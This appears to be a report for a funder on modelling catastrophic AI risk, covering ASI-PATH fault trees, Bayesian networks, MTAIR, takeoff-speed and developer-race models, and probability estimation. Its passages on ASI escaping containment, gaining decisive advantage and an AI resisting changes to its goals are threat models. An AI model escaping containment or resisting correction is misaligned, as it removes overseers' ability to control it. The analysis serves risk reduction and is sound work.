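- **Theory failure:** the idea is wrong, as when the developers choose a goal that turns out to be unsafe.
- **Implementation failure:** the idea is sound, but a coding error or hardware fault spoils it.
- **Adversary failure:** someone interferes, such as a rogue team member, a competitor, a misguided governing body or another AI.
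- **Other failure:** anything else.

An OR gate joins the five failures, so an approach succeeds only if it avoids all of them. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for no attempt, 0.5 for theory failure, 0.2 for implementation failure and 0.1 for each of the other two, each conditional on the earlier failures not happening. The approach then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.23. A perfect theory would double this to about 0.45, and the approach would still fail more often than not.

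Each kind of failure can occur before or during takeoff. With three approaches, five failure types and two periods, the tree has 30 bottom events, and the intervention "encourage safety research" has an arrow to each. The arrows can differ in strength. Barrett and Baum suggest that encouragement may work fairly well at getting developers to attempt a proof before takeoff. It may do little about flawed theory once takeoff has begun, when there might be no time to develop a better one.

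This branch includes enforcement by other AIs as a possible adversary, because an enforcing AI could interfere with another AI's safe goals. The intervention that reduces escapes could therefore also make goals less safe. The tree has no arrow for this harm or for the harm a misguided review board might do, but Barrett and Baum say their arrows are only illustrative.

| Intervention | Where ASI-PATH attaches it |
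|---|---|
| Review boards | Each route to a seed AI, and ASIs created without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | All 30 failures of human attempts at goal safety |
| Human enhancement | The three kinds of soft takeoff |
| Confinement | Escape from containment |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape from containment |

None of the five applies to the other three conditions, which are whether takeoff is possible, whether the AI makes its own goals safe, and whether anything deters it.

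The foundation's options do not match these rows exactly. Alignment research mainly addresses theory failure, while audits would help more with missing attempts, implementation failures and developers who use no containment. Research is the better choice on this tree if the foundation thinks the main problem is a lack of good ideas, and audits are better if it thinks companies would fail to use good ideas, provided that the auditors check for this. The Illinois audits, which test compliance, might not.

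### Gates that could be AND or OR

Barrett and Baum also divide the goal-safety branch by safety measure instead of by type of failure. The measures that developers can build into the seed AI include safe goals, stable goals, and openness to training. People can also take measures during takeoff. Barrett and Baum assume that no measure would work after takeoff, because the AI would already be superintelligent.

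The gate for goal safety failure is labelled "AND/OR?" because it was unclear whether the measures before and during takeoff are alternatives or both are needed. If either is enough, goal safety fails only when both fail, which is an AND gate. If both are needed, one failure is enough, which is an OR gate. Suppose the measures before takeoff fail with probability 0.5 and the measures during takeoff fail with probability 0.6, independently. Goal safety then fails with probability 0.30 under an AND gate and 0.80 under an OR gate.

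The four measures built into the seed AI feed into a second gate of this kind. An AI that is open to training might not need safe goals at launch, since people could correct its goals later, which suggests an AND gate. But safe goals may be useless if they are not also stable, which suggests an OR gate. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the four together fail with probability 0.06 under an AND gate and 0.94 under an OR gate.

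Uncertainty about which gates to use is structural uncertainty, or doubt about which steps belong in a model and how they connect. Barrett and Baum suggest running the model with each combination of gates and perhaps giving each a probability. With equal weights on the two versions of the upper gate, the average is 0.55, which neither version produces. The choice of gate can also change which intervention comes out best, so the separate results should be reported along with any average.

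The true structure may combine AND and OR. For example, safety might require either goals that are both safe and stable, or openness to training. Stability and openness may also conflict, since an AI that firmly keeps its present goals may resist having them changed.

This first version of ASI-PATH has no probabilities, so although it can show where an intervention acts and which pathways the intervention leaves open, it can't show which of two interventions would lower the risk more. Later work supplied probabilities for parts of the model.

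### Bayesian networks and shared causes

A hard takeoff gives people no chance to limit the AI's growth or train its goals along the way. ASI-PATH puts these two effects in different branches. Multiplying their probabilities as if the branches were independent ignores their common cause, as in the example of the two pumps from one factory.

A Bayesian network represents such links directly. Each node is an uncertain event, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The arrows may not form a loop. The probability of any full set of outcomes is then a product:

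P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, uses the standard example of a lawn. Rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, and rain also affects whether the sprinkler is on. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains with the sprinkler on, 0.80 with rain alone, 0.90 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither.

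If the gardener leaves the sprinkler off on rainy days, someone who sees it running can infer that it is probably not raining, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the rain. The probability of wetness after switching the sprinkler on is written P(wet | do(sprinkler on)), and the analyst calculates it by deleting the arrow from rain to sprinkler. An intervention is like switching the sprinkler on, so the foundation needs this kind of probability.

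The distinction matters for a law that requires confinement. Suppose half of developers are careful and half are careless. Careful developers confine their AIs 90% of the time, and 20% of their AIs have unsafe goals. Careless developers confine theirs 30% of the time, and 60% of their AIs have unsafe goals. An ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage with probability 0.3 if confined and 0.9 if not. It causes a catastrophe if it gains that advantage and has unsafe goals.

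| | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All projects, no law | 25.2% |
| Projects that happen to be confined | 9.0% |
| Projects that happen to be unconfined | 49.5% |
| All projects, if a law confines every AI | 12.0% |

The law would reduce the risk to 12%. An analyst who looked only at the projects that happened to be confined would expect 9%, overlooking that the law confines careless developers' AIs without making their goals any safer. A fault tree that used the average probabilities and assumed independence would also get the risk before the law wrong, at 0.54 × 0.40 = 21.6%.

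Forecasts raise the same problem. The thesis chapter describes a 2024 study by McCaslin and colleagues that used conditional trees, which branch forward like event trees but use events chosen for how much they would change a forecast. Experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 31.6% if a particular kind of AI warning incident happened by 2030 and at 14.3% if it did not. Preventing the incident would not necessarily halve the risk, because the incident might mostly be a sign that AI systems were already dangerous, and preventing it could remove a useful warning.

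### MTAIR, a map of disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes a broader attempt to map the debate about catastrophic risks from AI. The project built on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and published its model in parts from 2021. The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating decision models. Most nodes are claims that researchers dispute, such as that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, and the final nodes are kinds of failure. The central event is the development of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, which is a lower bar than ASI.

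One module covers research agendas in AI safety. In it, the world avoids misaligned high-level machine intelligence if nobody develops it, if people can correct problems as they appear, or if researchers align it ahead of time. The most detailed agenda is iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train an AI to imitate a person who has AI assistants, give that person the improved AI as an assistant, and repeat. For this research to succeed in the model, three things must be true:

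- it is ready before high-level machine intelligence arrives
- the resulting systems are competitive, which means affordable to train, competitive to run, and able to reach any level of capability
- the training objective is such that a system that met it perfectly would have the intended aims

With ASI-PATH, the foundation can ask whether research makes theory failure less likely. With this model, it can also ask whether a grant would speed the work up enough to matter, and whether companies could afford to use the result. If the three requirements had conditional probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the agenda would succeed with probability 0.10. A grant that sped up the research and raised the first probability to 0.5 would add 0.025. The model also has a node for extra time, which covers the possibility that an alarming event speeds up safety research.

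The team described this module as unfinished. Transparency research, which tries to reveal what happens inside an AI system, was hard to place because it supports several other agendas and may not be enough alone. The module also has no good way to count partial success, such as a project that misses its goal but produces insights that help others. A funder who relied on the module would probably undervalue both kinds of work.

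MTAIR also covers a broader range of failure modes than ASI-PATH. In one, a group of people uses well-aligned AI to gain decisive strategic advantage and then causes a catastrophe. In another, no one gains such an advantage, but competition between people using aligned systems still destroys most of what they value. Alignment research would not prevent either, and it might help the group in the first by giving it a more obedient AI.

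An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node changes the estimate for another. The link is not always causal, so a funder has to check that it is before using the arrow to predict the effect of an intervention.

The project planned to add numbers to its map later. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, its post on how to collect them, separates disagreements about quantities from disagreements about how the world works. The team also planned to add what it called meta-uncertainties, such as doubt about long-term forecasting and about the model's own structure. Before asking for any probabilities, it wanted to learn how experts used the terms, and it tested a method in which people sort cards into groups and explain their choices. The post says that the map may turn out to be more valuable than any estimates. That would be disappointing for ranking interventions, though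 the map could still show two funders why they disagree.

### Automating the maps

Building MTAIR by hand took a great deal of work. Meyer (2025) praises it as proof that formal models of AI risk arguments were possible, "even if arduously manual", in the preface to *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth. The thesis presents AMTAIR, a system that uses a language model to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, first extracting the claims and the links between them, then adding probabilities. According to Meyer, AMTAIR reduces weeks of work to minutes, but extraction remains imperfect and validation preliminary.

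If that holds up, the foundation could build a network for each of several authors and see whether the same intervention helps in all of them. Someone would still need to check the automated networks by hand. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, which is part of the same thesis, lists six probabilities for an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65). It gives the combined risk as about 5%, but they multiply to about 6.4%. The gap is small, but a similar error in the step that an intervention acts on could change that intervention's estimated value.

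Automation also cannot add what an author left out. If an essay describes how an ASI might escape but never mentions developers who use no containment, the extracted network will probably have no node for a law requiring containment.

### A pathway model from hazard to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) has six simpler flowcharts, each running from a hazard through an event to a consequence. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, environmental harm, and geopolitical conflict. Their endpoint is broader than existential catastrophe, since several million deaths would count.

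For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin took these steps from a fictional scenario and concedes that some readers may find them unrealistic. His safeguards mainly act before the hazard exists. One is to halt development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research.

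For gradual loss of control, the flowchart starts with generally capable AI, which displaces human workers until people lose their autonomy. Upstream safeguards are difficult because the hazard, capable AI, is useful and people want it. Most safeguards therefore have to act downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This gives the foundation a type of option that does not fit in ASI-PATH, such as paying for research on how people would live if AI took most jobs.

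Each flowchart follows only one scenario, and Chin assigns no probabilities. The model can help the foundation notice that all its options lie upstream, but it cannot show how much a downstream option would achieve.

Chin classes gradual loss of control as non-linear because it can involve feedback. For example, companies that rely on AI may employ fewer people, which weakens the people who might have objected, so companies rely on AI even more. Neither a fault tree nor an ordinary Bayesian network can represent this loop. An analyst can give each year its own copy of the Bayesian network's nodes, so that reliance on AI in one year affects employment in the next, but the network grows with every year added.

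### How much detail to include

| Structure | What it lets the foundation ask about an intervention | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which combinations of failures would it prevent? | Leaves out the order of events, and partial success |
| Event tree | Would it still help if an earlier step had gone badly? | Can double in size with each question |
| Influence diagram | Which probabilities would it change? | Needs estimates with and without it for every arrow |
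| Bayesian network | Does its effect remain when steps share a cause? | Table size doubles with each yes-or-no parent |
| MTAIR's map | Which disputed claims does its value depend on? | Years of work, and arrows that may not be causal |
| Chin's flowcharts | Does it act before or after the hazard exists? | One scenario for each risk |

The number of estimates a model needs rises quickly as it becomes more detailed. The 30 arrows from safety research in ASI-PATH would need 60 estimates, one with the intervention and one without it for each bottom event, and hardly any could be based on data. In a Bayesian network, a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities, so in practice the analyst has to assume some simple rule for combining the parents. A detailed model can therefore look more precise than a simple one while depending on more guesses.

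A smaller model is often enough, because anything that affects every option equally cancels out. Let *k* be the probability that takeoff is possible and someone creates a seed AI, *C* the probability that containment then fails, and *G* the probability that an uncontained ASI has unsafe goals and nothing stops it from acting on them. The risk is *k* × *C* × *G*. If alignment research lowers *G* by *g* and audits lower *C* by *c*, then

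benefit of research ÷ benefit of audits = (*k* × *C* × *g*) ÷ (*k* × *G* × *c*) = (*C* × *g*) ÷ (*G* × *c*)

Because *k* cancels, the foundation can leave out the branch on brain scans and neuromorphic designs when it compares these two options, even though that branch matters a great deal for the size of the risk. The foundation needs more detail about why containment and goal safety fail, because that is where its options differ. This shortcut stops working if an option also changes *k*. Alignment research could change *k* if it made AI more capable and brought a seed AI closer, and the foundation would then need the missing branch.

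## Adding time and competition between developers

ASI-PATH includes whether researchers will find a way to make an ASI's goals safe in time, but as a fault tree it can only represent this with a fixed probability, and it does not model when events happen. If a grant brought a safety method forward by two years, or a pause delayed AI by one, the analyst would have to work out separately how the new date changes the probability. The tree also treats a developer's carelessness as fixed, though a company may skip precautions mainly because it fears that a rival will finish first.

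### A toy race

The simplest way to add a clock is to give ASI and adequate safety measures a random arrival time each, and to ask which comes first. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose each has a constant chance of arriving in any short period, so that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 4 years for ASI and 8 years for safety. The yearly rates are then *a* = 1/4 and *s* = 1/8, and

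P(safety is late) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *s*) = 0.25 ÷ 0.375 = 0.67

The probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Doubling the speed of safety work raises *s* to 0.25, and halving the pace of AI lowers *a* to 0.125. Either change brings the probability down to 0.50, but the slowdown also doubles the expected wait for whatever benefits an ASI would bring.

During a pause of *d* years only the safety measures can arrive, and they fail to do so with probability e^(−*s* × *d*). The race then resumes where it stopped:

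P(safety is late after a pause) = 0.67 × e^(−*s* × *d*)

| Intervention | Probability that safety is late |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Safety work goes twice as fast | 0.50 |
| AI development goes half as fast | 0.50 |
| One-year pause, safety work at full speed | 0.59 |
| One-year pause, safety work at half speed | 0.63 |
| One-year pause, safety work stops too | 0.67 |

Safety work might slow down during a pause because researchers want newer models to study, or because companies cut their safety teams' budgets along with everything else. If safety work continued at full speed, a pause would have to last 2.3 years to do as much good as doubling the speed of safety work. If it continued at half speed, the pause would have to last 4.6 years.

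Under an exponential distribution, a project that has run for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Barrett and Baum (2017) distinguish progress by "insight", meaning breakthroughs, from progress by "grind", the repeated use of established techniques. A constant chance of success fits only insight. To model grind, we can require two stages each for ASI and safety, keeping the mean total times the same. Safety is then late with probability 0.74. Doubling the speed of safety work still lowers this to 0.50, a reduction of 0.24 rather than the 0.17 under the exponential distribution. A one-year pause reduces the probability by 0.08 in both versions. In the two-stage version, a pause would have to last about 3.1 years to match the doubling. The choice of distribution therefore shifts the comparison towards safety research.

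Late safety measures do not guarantee a catastrophe, because containment might hold or the ASI might be benign, so the result has to be multiplied by the other probabilities on the pathway. The rate *s* is the least well supported number in the calculation because, as Barrett and Baum observe, models of when safety measures might be ready are less developed than models of when ASI might arrive.

### When AI speeds up AI research

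The toy race gives AI development a constant pace, which would not hold during a takeoff.

Tom Davidson built an early formal model of takeoff in 2023, when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In this compute-centric model, capabilities rise continuously as more computing power goes into training, and AI systems speed up further progress as they take over more tasks, including research. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. This matters to a funder because an intervention that needs visible warning signs has to take effect within those three years. Users can try other assumptions on the website that accompanies Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

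In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computer chips, through better software alone. They start from a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that needs 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

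Their general version has one parameter, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling then takes longer or shorter than the one before by a factor of

2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1 the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, and if *r* is above 1, progress speeds up until *r* falls, perhaps because software nears a physical limit. The table shows how long five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take if the first took a month.

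| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months |

Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* is roughly 0.5 to 2 after accounting for fixed hardware. Within that range, the same improvement could take anywhere from less than three months to more than two and a half years. They estimate a 30–60% chance that software progress would accelerate once AI could fully automate AI research, if hardware then stayed constant and nobody intervened.

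They examine two obstacles to an explosion, limited computing power and long training times. The computing power available for experiments would be fixed, but better software would let each experiment use less of it, and AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. New systems take months to train, but if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into 8 months. Training time would therefore delay an explosion more than prevent it, as long as developers keep using some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period from automated research to superhuman AI up to three times as long.

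Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that even if the software feedback loop never starts or soon plateaus, an explosion could still come from feedback that also improves chips, or from feedback through the whole industrial chain (a "full-stack" explosion). These explosions might begin more gradually, which would presumably give export controls on chips more time to work. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas a full-stack explosion would spread it over many countries and industries.

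### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecast for full coding automation is 3–5 years later than that of the group's earlier model, partly because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

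After coding, the model turns to research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Taste alone can make progress accelerate if

*m* > *β*

where *m* is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency), and *β* measures how quickly further software progress gets harder. This is the same contest that *r* describes. With the parameters preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the condition holds in 38% of simulations. It is less decisive than it sounds, because many of the other simulations also reach ASI quickly, and the median time from Automated Coder to ASI is five years across all of them. Lifland's own median is two years, since he thinks the model leaves out reasons to expect a faster takeoff.

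The model's dates are sensitive to its assumptions about time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that a single parameter can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and the author doubts that anyone can determine its value because the time horizon itself is too poorly defined. In the toy race, changing the mean wait for ASI from 2 to 23 years lowers the probability that safety is late from 0.80 to 0.26.

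### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid dates and ask how close AI research is to the threshold. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is high when a developer needs little computing power to reach a given capability. The starting point is an economic growth model in which

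rate of improvement = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is research labour, λ is the return to adding more of it, and β captures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* rises. With positive β, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises, so a fixed staff achieves less and less. Cunningham and colleagues then let AI capabilities add to the research effort, which closes the loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

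return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points when effective training compute rises 2.7-fold. The condition is then 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so each ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

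They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. That gives ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09 per point. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that progress is not currently self-sustaining, though the figure seems to be rising.

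The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that instead of a threefold rate raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which reverses the conclusion. A METR survey of technical workers supports the original conclusion, since by the same arithmetic its self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times imply only 2–4% per ECI point. Research effort has also probably grown faster in 2026 than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold. The conclusion looks more likely right than wrong, but a funder should not treat it as settled. METR (2026), a summary by two of the economists, calls the calibration a first draft and names the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

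The loop can also accelerate and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. A bottleneck has a similar effect. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none. The total computing power needed falls by half and then stops falling, however good the AI becomes at that process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They add that AI might improve quickly at narrow, easily checked tasks without improving at the broader abilities that matter in the economy. An ASI needs those broader abilities, so acceleration in AI research would then make ASI seem closer than it is.

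Economic feedback can also matter, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. These loops could still raise total feedback above the threshold when the research loop alone falls short.

### What acceleration means for slowing down

In all of these models, acceleration depends on whether AI adds to research effort faster than research gets harder, and this affects which kind of slowdown works. Below that threshold, progress depends on growth in chips and staff, so capping either slows it substantially. Above it, capping their growth does not stop the acceleration. Eth and Davidson point out that a software explosion would quickly make much proposed AI regulation outdated, because it relies on computing power, for instance by requiring safety evaluations for models trained with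 more than a certain amount. Even if the acceleration fizzles out, software could still improve uncomfortably fast. With *r* = 0.7 and a one-month first doubling, it would improve about 30-fold in a year on frozen hardware, which they think is roughly comparable to the current yearly pace from all sources.

Slowing research by a given factor also adds less time when progress accelerates. Halving the speed of research adds 9.9 months to the five doublings if *r* is 0.7, but only 2.8 months if *r* is 2. A one-year pause adds a year either way, so the argument for a pause over a slowdown is strongest when *r* is high.

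In the toy race, a one-year pause that starts immediately lowers the probability that safety is late by 0.08. A pause that a treaty schedules for year 3 lowers it by only 0.025, because ASI or safety will already have arrived by then in two thirds of cases. The later pause would be as good only if safety work during it went about 3.6 times as fast as normal, perhaps because researchers had better AI systems to study and to help them. A pause that starts just before AI becomes superintelligent lowers the probability by the same 0.08 as an immediate one if safety work goes at normal speed, and by more if it is faster by then. But someone has to notice the moment and act, and if they fail half the time, half the benefit is lost. At *r* = 2, the software doublings would all finish within about 3.4 months of the start of the first, so a yearly audit like the one in Illinois could miss the whole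 takeoff.

Eth and Davidson therefore suggest setting triggers in advance. Companies could measure software progress continuously, report it to trusted outsiders, and commit not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent one, unless they have strong security, monitoring and outside approval of major decisions. Eth and Davidson also caution that if a pause around the point of full research automation covers only hardware, planners should expect software to keep improving.

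AI can speed up safety research as well. If it made both AI development and safety research four times as fast in the toy race, the race would end sooner, but safety would still be late with probability 0.67. If it made AI development four times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, the probability would rise to 0.80. This is a reason to start early on safety research that AI cannot easily speed up, perhaps because it needs slow human judgment about what counts as safe. The foundation would lose more by postponing this research than by postponing work that AI will later do cheaply.

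### A race between developers

So far the model has effectively had one AI project. If there are several, each has a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this with *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety in deciding which team wins.

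A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, which is worth *s* × *e* to it. It would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. These effects balance when

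*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. More teams and more enmity both make it worse.

The table gives the risk at *μ* = 2 for three assumptions about what teams know.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
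| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, merging five hostile teams into two lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.42, and halving their enmity without merging them lowers it to 0.45. Diplomacy that reduces hostility may therefore achieve nearly as much as regulation that forces mergers.

Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks with safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety is therefore Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, so a closer race is more dangerous.

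The results about the number of teams and about information both have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. With two teams and *μ* = *e* = 0.5, the risk is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but companies that publish benchmark scores are far from that situation.

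At least in this model, the foundation's audits could tighten the race if they published how capable a company's unreleased AI systems are, but not if they reported only on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy can make trust, and so agreements between teams, harder to build.

### Where the race model needs qualifying

The 2013 model has a single winner, a single moment of choice, and teams that know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. It also leaves out interventions that change the danger itself. If its equations are extended to cover safety research, that research can increase the risk. Suppose there are two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 0.25. Now suppose that alignment research halves the chance of disaster at every safety level. The risk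 would halve if the teams kept the same safety level, but because shortcuts are now less dangerous, they abandon their precautions altogether and the risk doubles to 0.5.

| | Safety level each team chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Audits that enforce a level of at least 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Research that halves the danger | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.125 |

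The example is extreme because real companies are less calculating, and some would keep their precautions out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. Economists call a milder form of this effect risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. The table suggests that research and audits may be more valuable together than separately if the audits enforce a real minimum, which the Illinois audits might not do.

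Later models drop the single moment of choice. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who race over many rounds and copy more successful strategies. When supremacy is close, developers who ignore precautions win, and society is worse off. But private and public interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race, more risk-taking would benefit society under some conditions. A rule that helps in a short race could therefore do harm in a long one. The model measures social welfare and treats a disaster as a setback that a society can survive, so the finding applies only partly to extinction.

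Developers also learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a takeoff model to several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. As an illustration, suppose a company's own discoveries feed back into its research with a strength of 0.6, and a rival's published discoveries with a strength of 0.5. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but the combined feedback is 1.1. Limits on publishing capability research could then matter more than limits on any one laboratory, though this secrecy might again make agreements harder.

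Competition also weakens a pause by only one developer. If two equally fast developers share the toy race's total pace and one pauses for a year, safety is late with probability 0.63, compared with 0.59 if both pause. With five equal developers, a pause by one reduces the probability only to 0.65. In the Armstrong model, a lone pause can increase the risk. A leader with a lead of 0.6 and *e* = 1 runs a risk of 0.4, and a pause that halves its lead raises the risk to 0.7, because the leader has to cut precautions to stay in front. A joint pause would leave the lead, and so the risk, unchanged. Neither model includes the possibility that a pause persuades rivals to follow, which is the usual reason for pausing first.

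## Estimating the probabilities

To choose between alignment research and audits, the foundation needs to know how likely containment is to fail, how likely an uncontained ASI is to cause a catastrophe, and how much each option would reduce the probability it targets. Nobody has observed an ASI, so analysts cannot estimate these probabilities by counting past failures. They have to combine the available data with expert judgement, and look for smaller events that would show early whether that judgement was sound.

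### From data to a distribution

In their 2017 chapter, Barrett and Baum suggest describing an uncertain input with a probability distribution and, for a yes-or-no event, a beta distribution, which works like a record of *y* occurrences in *n* trials. If one expert says that 2 in 10 developers use no containment and another says 20 in 100, both estimate 20%, but the second is more certain. If auditors then examine five developers and find that four use no containment, adding these cases to each record gives 6 in 15, or 40%, for the first expert and 24 in 105, or 23%, for the second.

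A year without warning signs can also be evidence. Suppose one theory of takeoff implies a 50% chance of a certain warning sign each year, and another implies 10%. An analyst who thinks the theories equally likely, and then sees a year without the sign, should lower the probability of the first to (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36.

When there is neither data nor expert judgement, analysts sometimes treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Barrett and Baum warn that the result then depends on the structure of the model. Each such input averages 0.5, so using this method for the two main branches of ASI-PATH gives a risk of 0.5² = 25%, while using it for the model's six conditions gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The more detailed tree lowers the estimated risk by a factor of 16 without adding any information.

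The models of AI progress have the best data, because analysts can extrapolate from records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. For containment and goal safety, which have very little data, Barrett and Baum recommend adding intermediate claims that people can test. For example, a forecaster who estimates the probability that an ASI will escape could also estimate how likely a current AI system is to break out of its test environment next year. The second forecast provides little direct information about an ASI, but people will soon be able to check it against what happened.

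### Asking experts

Barrett and Baum cite evidence that forecasts of AI progress, including those by experts, have often been substantially wrong. They think better questions would help. The questions should be on matters where experts exist, draw on what those experts know, and ask for distributions instead of single dates or percentages.

They also propose dividing the work, since people who understand ASI may know little about forecasting, and vice versa. ASI specialists would help decide which steps belong in the model, and forecasters would estimate how much time and money such steps usually take. For example, the foundation could ask an alignment researcher what has to go right for a safety method to work, and a forecaster how often research programmes of that size finish on schedule.

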